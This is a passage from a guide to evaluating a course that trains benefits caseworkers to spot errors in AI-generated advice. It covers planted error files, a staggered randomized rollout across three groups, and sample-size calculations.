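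Normally, a caseworker should hear soon after a test whether she caught the error in it, because feedback helps her learn. During an evaluation, the office should delay that feedback. Otherwise staff who have not yet taken the course would learn from the test too, and the course would seem less effective than it is.

### Staggering the rollout

Few employers can train everyone at once, which makes a fair comparison possible. The participating municipalities can divide their caseworkers into three groups, draw lots for the order in which the groups take the course, and plant files for all caseworkers throughout the year.

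| Group | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| B | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| C | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Comparing trained caseworkers with untrained ones protects the evaluation against other changes during the year. Suppose the supplier releases a new model in July whose errors are harder to see. Group C, still untrained, falls from catching 50 percent of errors to 42 percent. Group A catches 50 percent before the course and 52 percent in the summer. The course would seem almost useless if evaluators looked only at group A's two-point gain, but group A did ten points better than untrained colleagues who used the same model.

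Colleagues who sit together talk about what they have learned, so untrained staff may pick up part of the course. Choosing whole teams for training by lot reduces this problem, but the trial then needs more caseworkers because people in the same team tend to resemble each other.

The number of error cases needed depends on the improvement that the municipalities want to be able to detect. Suppose untrained caseworkers catch 50 percent of errors, and the course would be worthwhile if it raised this to 60 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement, a comparison of two groups needs

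(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 error cases per group.

It would be tempting to give 385 errors to a handful of caseworkers. But one person's results are related, because a careful caseworker tends to do well on all her files. The within-person correlation measures how strong this is, from 0 for no relationship to 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. If it is 0.1 and each caseworker gets 20 errors, the number of cases has to go up by a factor of

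1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

Each group then needs 385 × 2.9 ≈ 1,117 error cases. At 20 per person, that is about 56 officials in each group, or 112 in total. The pilot described earlier needed only 35 per group because its calculation used a smaller typical difference between caseworkers, 10 percentage points instead of about 16.

| Errors per official | Officials per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74 |
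| 20 | 56 |
| 40 | 48 |

Doubling the errors per official from 20 to 40 doubles the time each person spends but reduces the size of each group by only eight. Even with hundreds of errors per official, each group would need about 39 people to average out the differences between them.

Testing everyone before the first course starts is a better way to reduce the number of officials needed. If each official is tested on 20 errors beforehand and her own skill stays about the same, the researchers can adjust for her earlier score. Under the assumptions above, about 30 officials per group would then be enough. A benefits office with 40 caseworkers still couldn't provide that many. With 20 per group and no earlier scores, a trial there could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 50 to about 66 percent.

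The same planted files show whether trained caseworkers reject sound advice more often. The municipalities should decide beforehand how large an increase they would accept, since rejecting sound advice can also harm a claimant.

The municipalities should also agree on what to do if the result is unclear. With 56 officials per group, a measured improvement of 4 points would have a 95 percent range of about −3 to 11 points. The course might be useless or well worth the money, so they should test more caseworkers before dropping it or making it compulsory.
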